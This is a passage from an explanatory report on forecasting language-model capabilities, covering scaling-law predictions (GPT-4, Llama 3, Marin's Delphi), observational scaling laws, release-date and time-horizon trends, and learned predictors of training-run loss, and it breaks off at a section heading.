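OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code by fitting a power law in compute, plus a constant for the irreducible loss, to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began but used no results from that run. OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate, and its graph shows the actual loss very close to the fitted curve.

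OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that a program solves if it passes automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants. The formula forecasts an average of the logarithms of pass rates rather than the usual benchmark score. This average gives extra weight to problems a model rarely solves, and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. A small model may need a huge number of attempts to solve a hard problem even once, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before training finished, again using only information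 from before training.

The report's graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. These results are good evidence that developers can forecast improvement on problems that small models sometimes solve, but they give no evidence about the 15 problems OpenAI left out, where GPT-4 was most likely to show an ability that small models lacked.

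For one task in the report, extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether taking a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they became larger, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task and presented it as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

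*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the ARC-Challenge accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The team first used pilot models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP to predict the large model's loss on the benchmark. It then converted that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to the pilots and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest pilot.

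Meta published that forecast after training, alongside the result, and reported it for only one benchmark, so readers can't tell whether the method would have done as well on others. The Llama 2 models also had a different data mixture and tokeniser from Llama 3, so the forecast's accuracy depended on the relationship between loss and benchmark score being much the same for both.

### Model ladders

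Bhagia and colleagues' backtest covered eight benchmarks, so it gives a better idea of the typical error. They trained a "ladder" of models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters on different numbers of tokens. They used it to predict the benchmark performance of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens.

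On MMLU, both steps worked well. The predictions of task loss were off by 1.3% for one model and 0.2% for the other. When the team gave the sigmoid the true task losses, its predictions of accuracy were off by 0.3% and 0.5%. With the two steps combined, the predictions of accuracy were off by 1.3% and 0.7%.

The errors were under two points on four benchmarks but averaged 6.9 points on the other four. Bhagia and colleagues found that the less predictable benchmarks often had noisy measurements. Noise makes the curves harder to fit and the target's score less certain. On a test of 500 questions, for example, a model that would get 60% right in the long run will often score two points higher or lower by chance. Training fewer ladder models to save compute also tended to make the forecasts worse.

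Meta predicted Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score well, but the ladder's forecast for the same benchmark was off by about 17%. One likely reason is that Meta fitted its sigmoid to data that included Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, while the largest ladder model had 1.3 billion. The ladder's forecast therefore required extrapolating both the loss and the conversion from loss to score.

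### Delphi

Marin's Delphi forecast is among the strongest published results for predicting loss, because the team registered it in advance and released the models. Open Athena, the organisation behind Marin, published it in 2026 under the title "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". Delphi starts with a recipe that turns any compute budget into a full model configuration. The team trained several models at each of a series of budgets, starting at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and traded parameters against training tokens to find the balance that gave the lowest loss.

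The Marin team fitted the scaling law to smaller models and held out runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. Each held-out run used the best model size according to the recipe, and the team trained several of them from more than one random start. The largest held-out run used 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, which therefore used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the largest held-out run had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. The final loss of that run was within 0.2% of the forecast.

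On the corrected Chinchilla curve, an error of 0.2% at that scale equals about 11% more or less compute, which is small compared with a 300-fold gap. The error is also far below the 3.5% by which the loss can vary between random starts, according to Choshen and colleagues. Either Delphi's runs vary much less than that or the forecast was partly lucky.

The 300-fold gap is in compute, and the gap in model size is much smaller. Marin also trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, using 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest run had less than four times as many parameters as that model and was trained on about 90 times as many tokens.

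The 0.2% error is for loss only. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K with the two-step method. Delphi's small models score near chance on these benchmarks, so the team fitted the sigmoid to other developers' models. The benchmark forecasts therefore depend on those models as well as on Delphi's smooth loss curve.

The approach has also worked for a different architecture, mixture-of-experts. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, finished within 1% of its registered loss forecast. That run also took about 10^23 FLOP. Marin's 535-billion-parameter Hero Run later finished pre-training on 5 November 2026. All these runs are well below frontier scale.

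### How many pilots, and how far to extrapolate

Most developers have to choose between a few large pilots and many small ones. Choshen and colleagues found that larger pilots are generally more useful because the forecast doesn't have to extrapolate as far. But a single unusual model can distort a fit, and several small models can reduce that risk with less compute than one large model. *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, summarises Choshen and colleagues' advice as saying that five models are ample.

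The guide also recommends using losses recorded during each pilot's training as well as the final ones. This made the forecasts much more accurate, even though in theory a half-trained model is not the same as one that was meant to stop at that point. The first 10% or so of each run should be left out, since early losses follow a different pattern. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits laws to whole training trajectories, including those of evaluation scores.

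The guide sets no fixed limit on extrapolation, but its results show how quickly the error can grow. The team took the constants for the effect of model size from another family and estimated the rest from smaller models of the target's own family. For OPT, a family of models from Meta, it predicted the loss of the version with 175 billion parameters:

| Largest model in the fit | Gap in parameters | Error in the loss |
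|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | about 6 times | 15% |
| 13 billion parameters | about 13 times | 25% |
| 8.7 billion parameters | about 20 times | 37% |

OPT was the worst case, but with the same shortcut the team predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter models with an error of less than 1%. A developer with almost no budget for pilots might therefore train one model and borrow the remaining constants, but it wouldn't know in advance whether its prediction error would be closer to OLMo's or OPT's.

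Choshen and colleagues suggest that predictions with errors of up to 20% can still help developers choose between designs, since some design choices change the loss by more than that. Forecasting capabilities requires much greater accuracy. In the worked example, 20% of the loss is 0.39, more than twice the 0.154 by which unlimited parameters and data could reduce it.

The accuracy of a prediction also depends on which formula is fitted. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a new one on a collection of runs called Farseer. With the full collection, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large on the most distant runs as inside the range of the fit, and the new formula was only slightly better on those runs. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the collection, the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant runs became four times larger, and the new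 formula's error was 84% lower than that. A developer can compare formulas for its own recipe by holding out its largest pilot runs, fitting each formula to the rest, and checking which one best predicts the held-out runs.

### Predicting beyond every past model

The strongest argument for a fitted trend is that it can predict a better result than any in the data it was fitted to. Judging by the corrected Chinchilla curve, which is only a rough guide to Delphi, even the lowest possible nearest-neighbour forecast of the loss for Delphi's largest run would have been about 19% too high. The scaling law's forecast was off by 0.2%.

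This matters most at the frontier. Pilots are also cheap relative to the final run, and the developer can train them before committing to that run. The developer can also write down the forecast in advance, as Marin did, so that others can check it against the result.

Developers can also use a fitted trend to detect problems during training. If the loss rises well above the forecast, something may have gone wrong with the data or the code. A developer with only a roughly comparable past model to go by might not notice.

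### The pilots must share the final run's recipe

The method's main weakness is that the constants describe only one training recipe. Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants differ greatly between model families, including those for how quickly more parameters or data reduce the loss. A developer who changes the data mixture or architecture after running the pilots can't be sure that the old constants still apply. Coding mistakes can also affect the loss. Pythia's developers fixed inconsistencies in the code for their family of open models and retrained the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the two versions differed in loss by 40%.

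Models can share a recipe and still need different settings. The best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, depends on the model's size and the length of training. Delphi's recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs, and for the largest run this correction alone cuts it to about a fifth of the reference value. *Scaling with Collapse* found that the loss curves of small and large models line up after a simple rescaling, but only when developers choose such settings well for each amount of data. If the settings suit the pilots better than the final run, the forecast loss will be too low.

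The forecast also depends on the forecaster's choices. McLeish and colleagues trained models of up to 2 billion parameters with many shapes and learning rates, and found that these choices affected what the fitted laws recommended. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can all change the conclusions. A developer could therefore get a lower capability forecast by choosing a different reasonable method.

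Developers also tend to change large runs during training. Dial (2026) shows in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Marin updated the data mixture and increased the length of documents the model could read during its 535-billion-parameter run. A developer can include planned changes in its pilots, but not a fix for a problem that appears halfway through the large run.

A larger gap is that Delphi's pilots and its largest run are all base models, with no post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that post-training can make models with the same budget very different. To forecast a finished model from pilots, a developer would have to post-train the pilots in the same way, and small models may not respond as large ones do. Using the same recipe for small and large models also doesn't solve the problem of abilities that appear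 abruptly.

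## Fitting a trend across models from many developers

A developer can train its own pilot models, but outsiders usually have to work with published ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that open model families typically come in only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. But there are thousands of public models across all families, and they cover a much wider range of compute than any one family. Many have also been post-trained, unlike most pilot models.

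### Why equal compute does not give equal capability

Pooling these models is hard because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. For example, they divide compute differently between parameters and training tokens. The plan for 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens uses 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the ratio that gives the lowest loss for the compute. Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens because it is cheaper to run.

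Forecasters can correct for this by converting each run to its scaled compute, the smallest amount of compute that would have reached the same loss. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a model with 77 billion parameters and 1.42 trillion training tokens would match the plan's loss of 1.971, so the plan's scaled compute is:

6 × (7.7 × 10^10) × (1.42 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

For a pooled trend, the plan therefore counts as a run of about 61% of its actual size.

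This correction doesn't account for differences in how useful each developer's training text is. Ruan and colleagues' collection includes the Phi models, whose developers used synthetic training text, and StarCoder, a family trained specifically on code. The same increase in compute is unlikely to improve both families equally on a programming test.

Training methods also improve over time. If the largest models in a collection are also the newest, the slope of a trend in compute includes gains from better methods and is too steep. If recent small models match older large ones, the slope is too shallow. Extending either line to a new run carries the error into the forecast.

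### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues deal with the differences in efficiency by adding a step between compute and score. They assume that a short list of capability scores, S, describes each model, and they relate it to everything else with three equations:

result on standard benchmark i ≈ γ(i) · S

S ≈ θ × log C + ν, with separate θ and ν for each model family

log-odds of the score on a new task ≈ β · S + α, with the same β and α for all families

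The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. (The paper writes the equations for errors instead of scores, which only changes the signs.)

To find the capability scores, Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most between models, then the sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first sum explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The first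 is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so they call it general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

Within each family, the first capability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation (an R² above 0.9). This supports the second equation, but less strongly than it may seem, because a line usually fits a handful of rising points well. For example, a line through the three invented models in the section on comparables has an R² of 0.98.

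To see what the extra step achieves, suppose only one capability score, S, matters, and the log-odds of success on a new task are S − 4.

| | S at 10^23 FLOP | Score on new task | S at 10^24 FLOP | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 3 | 27% | 5 | 73% |
| Family B | 4 | 50% | 6 | 88% |

Family B needs about a third of family A's compute to reach the same capability. A single curve from compute to score would run between the two families and predict a score of about 38% at 10^23 FLOP, which is 11 points too high for A and 12 too low for B. The observational law fits both families because each has its own line from compute to capability, and they share only the curve from capability to score.

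The team tested the method on results that are hard to predict from compute alone. It used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that take several steps and actions. Programming ability mattered most for this prediction. The team also used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how much larger models would gain from reasoning step by step or from taking the most common of several answers. It applied the method to emergent abilities as well.

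These were backtests on existing models, although the team registered its fitted laws so that others could check them against later models. The GPT-4 prediction also used GPT-4's own scores on standard benchmarks, so nobody could have made it before training GPT-4. It is still good evidence that standard benchmarks can predict agent performance, which saves a lot of testing.

### What the method needs for an untrained model

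A planned model has no benchmark results, so the developer has to estimate its capability scores from its compute and its family's values of θ and ν. To estimate those two constants, the developer still needs at least two smaller pilot models with the same recipe. Other developers' models then supply the curve from capability to benchmark score, much as the Llama 2 models did in Meta's forecast for Llama 3.

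Small errors in the pilots' capability scores can grow much larger when the line is extended to more compute. In the invented example, suppose a developer's pilots at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP have true capability scores of 0 and 2. The line reaches 6 at 10^24 FLOP, and the forecast is 88%. If benchmark noise shifts each pilot's measured score by 0.2, to 0.2 and 1.8, the line reaches only 5, an error of 1, and the forecast falls to 73%. Such noise is likely with very small pilots, because they score near chance on many benchmarks.

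Without pilots, the forecaster has to take θ and ν from another family, which amounts to choosing a comparable. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out that an older family's line leaves out later improvements in methods, so the forecast tends to be too low.

Even when a developer has pilot models, predicting a task score from capability scores relies on comparable past models. Principal component analysis works much like the matrix factorisation that Zhang and colleagues used to fill gaps in a table of scores. The forecast therefore assumes that a new model will do about as well on the new task as past models with the same capability scores. This assumption could fail if a developer trains heavily for one kind of task, such as breaking into computer systems, and scores on standard benchmarks barely change.

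Where the method applies, it requires little testing. Ruan and colleagues found that testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models is enough to fit the curve for a new benchmark. A regulator could do that with public models but would still need the developer's pilot results to place the planned model on the curve.

### Epoch AI's BIG-Bench study

An earlier study, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), pooled model families without giving each its own efficiency. It covered 11 architectures at 36 model sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. It used a scaling law to convert each model's parameters and tokens to scaled compute, then fitted an S-shaped curve from scaled compute to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. To backtest the curve, the study left out the models with the most compute and predicted their scores from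 the rest.

For scores averaged over many tasks, the mean absolute error was about 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with longer extrapolations. Fitting the curve also required some models that already did better than chance, because it was hard to predict from weak models alone when a steep rise would begin.

Forecast accuracy varied much more on single tasks. Forecasts were within 10% for over half of the tasks but much further off for some, especially those with multiple-choice scoring. They still beat both chance and a baseline that used each task's average score.

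Averaging explains part of the difference. If forecasts for 20 tasks had independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Real errors are partly shared between tasks, so the gain is smaller, but an average can look predictable even when many of the tasks in it are not. A forecast of one dangerous skill will probably have an error closer to those for single tasks.

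The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models date from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length, and compute at the frontier now grows tenfold in less than two years. The study estimated that models would reach human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a score of 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26. These two compute figures differ by a factor of about eight, even though the forecast was for an aggregate score.

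### The upper range of scores at a given compute

An average curve describes a typical model, but a developer may care more about how well a model could score with the best post-training at its compute budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates this upper range by fitting a curve for each of six benchmarks that should lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. The team avoided fitting the very highest scores because outliers were common in every family.

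The team collected about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 open models itself. The data span 2022 to 2026. The team assigned each model the pre-training compute of its base model, so dozens of fine-tuned versions of one base model can have the same compute but very different scores.

The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. The curve with the lowest total penalty therefore has about 2% of models above it. The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute and can never fall as compute increases.

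The next table gives the curve's values at 10^24 FLOP, close to the compute of the 30-billion-parameter plan.

| Benchmark | Upper range at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve move over time? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Somewhat |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-Bench) | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Yes, upwards |
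| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Little |

To see whether the curves would hold for later models, the team divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each up to March 2025. It fitted the curves on one period and tested them on the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the curve in the earliest test. The MATH curve kept rising in later periods, so a developer who used an old one would have underestimated the score it could reach with its compute.

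Across all six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The curve's advantage was smaller on the penalty used for fitting, which was about 21% lower than the flat line's. A more flexible curve did no better than the sigmoid on new models.

The 2.2-point figure is an error in the share of models that landed above the line, not an error in their scores, and it doesn't reflect how far above the line they landed. If 2% of models should be above the line, a miss of 2.2 points in the worrying direction means that 4.2% are, about twice as many as intended.

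The test was also easier than a real forecast for a frontier model. The team predicted only one period ahead, while a large run can take longer than a quarter to plan and train. They also restricted the test to compute levels that appeared in both periods, so every prediction was an interpolation. A developer planning a run within the range of existing open models can use the results directly, but the results include no error figure for a run with more compute than any past model.

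### How post-training separates models with equal compute

Two models built on the same base have the same pre-training compute, so the difference between their scores must come from what their developers did afterwards. The size of that difference depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling* found that base models scored close to the upper range for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

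A plausible explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from the huge amount of text in pre-training, and later stages can add few more. Post-training can change how the model uses what it has learned, for instance by teaching it to work through a problem in steps or stick to a requested format. This fits the 77-point gap on the AIME competition between OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think, although their pre-training data also differs. It also fits how the curves changed over time, since the upper range moved on the same two tests where base models lagged furthest.

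The upper range of post-trained results also rose fairly consistently with compute, while a base model with more compute often scored lower than a smaller one from another family. The study concludes that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the model's raw accuracy after pre-training. Some of this regularity is expected from the method, because the 98th percentile of a large group varies less than a single base model's score.

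For a planned model, the curve gives roughly an upper estimate. Most models with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training will score below 53.9% on MATH Level 5, and an ordinary post-training recipe may leave the new model far below that. The upper estimate is still more useful for safety if the developer intends to release the weights, because other people can then apply better post-training than the developer did. But it reflects only the recipes in the data. The study acknowledges that a new kind of recipe could raise scores at every level of compute. The only sign would be too many new models scoring above the curve, after they had already been trained.

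### Forecasting the frontier from release dates

Outsiders often can't fit a trend against compute for the most capable models, because developers no longer publish it. Release dates are always public, and a trend over release date captures both growth in compute and improvements in methods without the forecaster having to measure either.

Pimpale and colleagues compared the two inputs in a backtest on 38 models. They predicted frontier scores, meaning the best result so far at a given date or level of compute, on the six benchmarks in the table above. They tried predicting the score directly from the input and also through an intermediate measure. That measure was either the first principal component of other benchmarks, as in observational scaling laws, or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

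The team measured the root-mean-square error, which squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large misses count for more than they do in a mean absolute error. In percentage points, the errors were:

| Step in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

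Release date was a better predictor than compute with either intermediate step. But only a few of the 38 models were ever at the frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence.

In a second comparison, the team predicted the scores of all the models, not just the frontier ones. Predictions from release date had an error of 14.6 points, while predictions from compute had an error of 10.2. Release date did worse because it gives the same forecast for a small model and a huge one released in the same week. A date trend is therefore reasonable for predicting the best model of next year, whoever makes it, but it is a poor guide to a particular planned run unless that run will be at the frontier. A developer also can't use it to estimate how much risk it would avoid by training a smaller model.

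### How the forecasts for early 2026 turned out

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how unreleased models would score on three agent benchmarks in January 2026. They predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software. Cybench consists of cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, with the expert baseline set at a score of 1.

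The forecasts come in low and high versions because an agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The low forecast assumes the simple scaffold, and the high forecast uses the best public results.

| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 |
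|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was somewhat too high and the low one much too low. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results published before the forecast date and about six points below the high forecast. When the benchmark's developers tested the same model with a minimal scaffold that provides little more than a command line, it solved about 74% of the tasks, some 20 points above the low forecast. That gap is only approximate because the low forecast was for a different simple scaffold.

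The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds had shrunk from about 29 points to about seven. One likely cause is that developers had begun training models to reason and use tools, so they depended less on the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that a shift to reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, because nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through pre-training. They did not adjust the forecast for this possibility, and it turned out to be too low.

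Their date forecasts had wide intervals. They expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For Cybench, the date was December 2026, with a three-year interval. December 2026 was also the central date for an agent to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of almost eight years probably reflects the uncertainty fairly, but a developer planning safeguards would learn very little from it.

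### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no maximum score, which avoids one weakness of benchmark forecasts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) fitted a trend to release date, not compute, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend has the form:

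horizon(t) = horizon(0) × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.

METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 50 minutes. With a doubling time of seven months, the frontier should have reached about two hours by November 2025:

50 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 122 minutes.

METR later estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month. This estimate is more than twice the forecast and on its own implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. METR had noted in the original paper that the trend might have sped up in 2024. But the new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which just includes the two-hour forecast.

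A small change in the doubling time greatly changes a long-range forecast. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 116-fold if it doubles every three and a half months. Forecasters therefore have to decide, on grounds other than the equation itself, whether to fit the whole history, which gives more data, or only recent models, which may better reflect current methods.

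Like other date trends, time-horizon trends describe the best available models, so anyone forecasting a particular run from them has to assume that the run will keep up with those models. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks. An estimate that models will soon complete day-long programming projects doesn't translate into a probability that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

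### Capability indices and a model above the trend

A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so several groups combine many benchmarks into an index that can keep rising. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)*, that model scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 42 benchmarks. Elo ratings and the principal component from observational scaling laws serve a similar purpose. All of these measures have drawbacks. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models people compared at the time, and Pimpale and colleagues note that a principal component also stops rising once models saturate every benchmark in it.

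A new model can score much higher than its developer's previous one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the cheaper Flash line, had scored 30. A forecast that treated the older model as the closest comparable and reused its score would have been 23 points too low. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from the cheaper line, had already scored 41 and would have been a better starting point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, but it was probably not available as a comparable when Google planned Argon.

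Argon and GPT-6 Astra reached the same score, but Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000. Using more computation to answer a task can raise a score, and a trend in pre-training compute does not include that computation. Forecasters predicting an index score therefore need to specify how much computation the model will use per task.

Google DeepMind compared Argon with a trend in its own internal index while considering whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the index had risen at a steady rate and that Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, but found that AI was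 automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

The company's head gave a different emphasis the following month. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to improve its successors, a significant factor in the company's stronger position and linked it to the faster pace of releases. Both accounts could be true, because AI could have contributed to recent models without making the whole research process much faster. But a forecaster would expect different things from the next model under each account, because extra compute for one run gives a one-time gain unless the company keeps increasing it, while faster research could make every later model arrive ahead of schedule.

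A single score above a date trend doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Frontier compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a date trend already includes the usual increase. If compute growth explained the whole trend, a run with three times the expected compute would score what the trend predicts for about eight months later, even with no improvement in research. The same model might fall exactly on a trend fitted to compute instead of date. If it still scored above that trend, better methods would be a more likely cause, whether people or AI systems had found them.

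Outsiders can't run this check without knowing Argon's training compute, and DeepMind compared the model with the trend only after training it. Why Argon is above the trend matters in practice because Anthropic, for example, has a safety threshold that depends on the rate of progress. Several more models above the trend would be stronger evidence of acceleration than Argon alone, but a developer that waited for that evidence would already have trained those models.

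## Predictors learned from records of past training runs

A scaling law uses only two or three facts about a planned run. Training records contain many more, including the data recipe, the learning rate, the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between parameter updates) and the optimizer (the rule for making those updates). These settings can change a model's loss without changing its size or compute. Several groups have built predictors that use archives of these records to forecast results for a new configuration, so nobody has to write a formula for the effect of each setting.

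*Meta Models* (October 2026) comes closest to directly comparing predictions based on comparable past models with those based on fitted trends. Li and Liu gathered 11,091 training runs in six collections and compared several learned predictors with scaling-law formulas. All their tests are backtests except for one forecast made during a run, and most of the models have about a billion parameters or fewer.

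### Four ways to use an archive

The simplest predictor is nearest neighbours, which averages the results of the most similar past runs. Someone has to decide how much each setting counts towards similarity.

XGBoost, a widely used program, works this out from the records. It starts with a rough forecast, such as the average loss of all past runs, and builds a small decision tree that predicts how far each run was from that average. It adds part of the tree's correction to the forecast, builds another tree for the errors that remain, and repeats this hundreds of times:

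forecast = average past loss + s × [tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree M]

The small number s keeps any single tree from having too much influence. Settings that affect the loss appear in far more trees than settings that don't. Past runs that most trees put in the same group as the planned run act as its neighbours, so XGBoost is still fairly close to looking up comparable past runs.

It has the same weakness, because decision trees cannot extend a trend beyond their training data. If the largest past model has 500 million parameters and all other settings are equal, XGBoost forecasts the same loss for planned models with one billion and 100 billion parameters.

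NCPL, which Huaqing Zhang, Kaiyue Wen and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2026, is a language model fine-tuned on records of past training runs. It takes a configuration written as text and returns a predicted loss. Of these predictors, it is the least like a forecast from comparable past models, because fine-tuning stores the records in the model's parameters and nobody can look up which runs a forecast came from. Writing the settings as text also makes the prediction depend on their order, which should make no difference. When Li and Liu reordered the same settings, NCPL's average error rose to between 1.8 and 4 times its usual level.

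TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial tables of numbers to fill in a missing value using the other rows. To forecast a training run, the user gives it a table with one row for each past run and one for the planned run, whose loss is left blank. TabPFN predicts that loss and gives a range, without further training. Using 3,225 past runs as examples, it made 1,905 forecasts in under two seconds on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning NCPL for the same job takes an estimated 7 to 24 processor-hours.

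Like a comparables forecast, TabPFN uses the table of past runs each time it makes a prediction, so a developer can add or remove a run and see how the forecast changes. But the way the network combines the rows is much harder to inspect than a list of three neighbours and their weights.

### Correcting a fitted law

The learned predictors in these tests do not replace the scaling law. Li and Liu first fit the Chinchilla formula to each collection, then have TabPFN predict only the residual, which is the difference between a run's actual loss and the formula's value:

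forecast = loss from the Chinchilla formula + predicted residual

If the formula gives a loss of 2.40 for a hypothetical plan, and similar past runs with the same high learning rate ended about 0.04 above the formula, the forecast is 2.44. For a much larger run with the same settings, the formula might give 2.10, so the forecast would be 2.14, even if no past run had a loss below 2.30. This is the same remedy as adjusting each neighbour's score for extra compute before averaging. It assumes that runs at the new scale depart from the formula as past runs did.

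Results on Marin's Delphi models show how much the formula contributes. Li and Liu gave the predictors 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used them to predict the final losses of seven larger runs: three at 10^21, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23 FLOP.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error on the seven larger runs |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, predicting residuals | 0.0093 |
| Marin's own earlier forecast | 0.0182 |
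| TabPFN, predicting the loss without a formula | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 runs | 0.149 |
| NCPL as released | 0.204 |

Removing the formula made TabPFN's error almost six times larger. The formula also predicted poorly on its own, so the result depends on combining the two. Marin's own scaling-law forecast had about an eighth of the Chinchilla formula's error, so a learned predictor that beats one fitted law may not beat the best one available.

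TabPFN was also much less accurate on the largest run, where accuracy matters most, than its average suggests. It was off by 0.005 to 0.006 at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, but by 0.032 at 10^23. Marin's own forecast for the 10^23 run was within 0.2%, which is about 0.005 for a loss between 2 and 3. If both figures refer to the same measure of loss, TabPFN had the lower average error because it did better on the six smaller runs, while the scaling law was much more accurate on the longest extrapolation. Marin had also registered its forecast in advance, while Li and Liu tested TabPFN on finished models.

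### Ranking training settings

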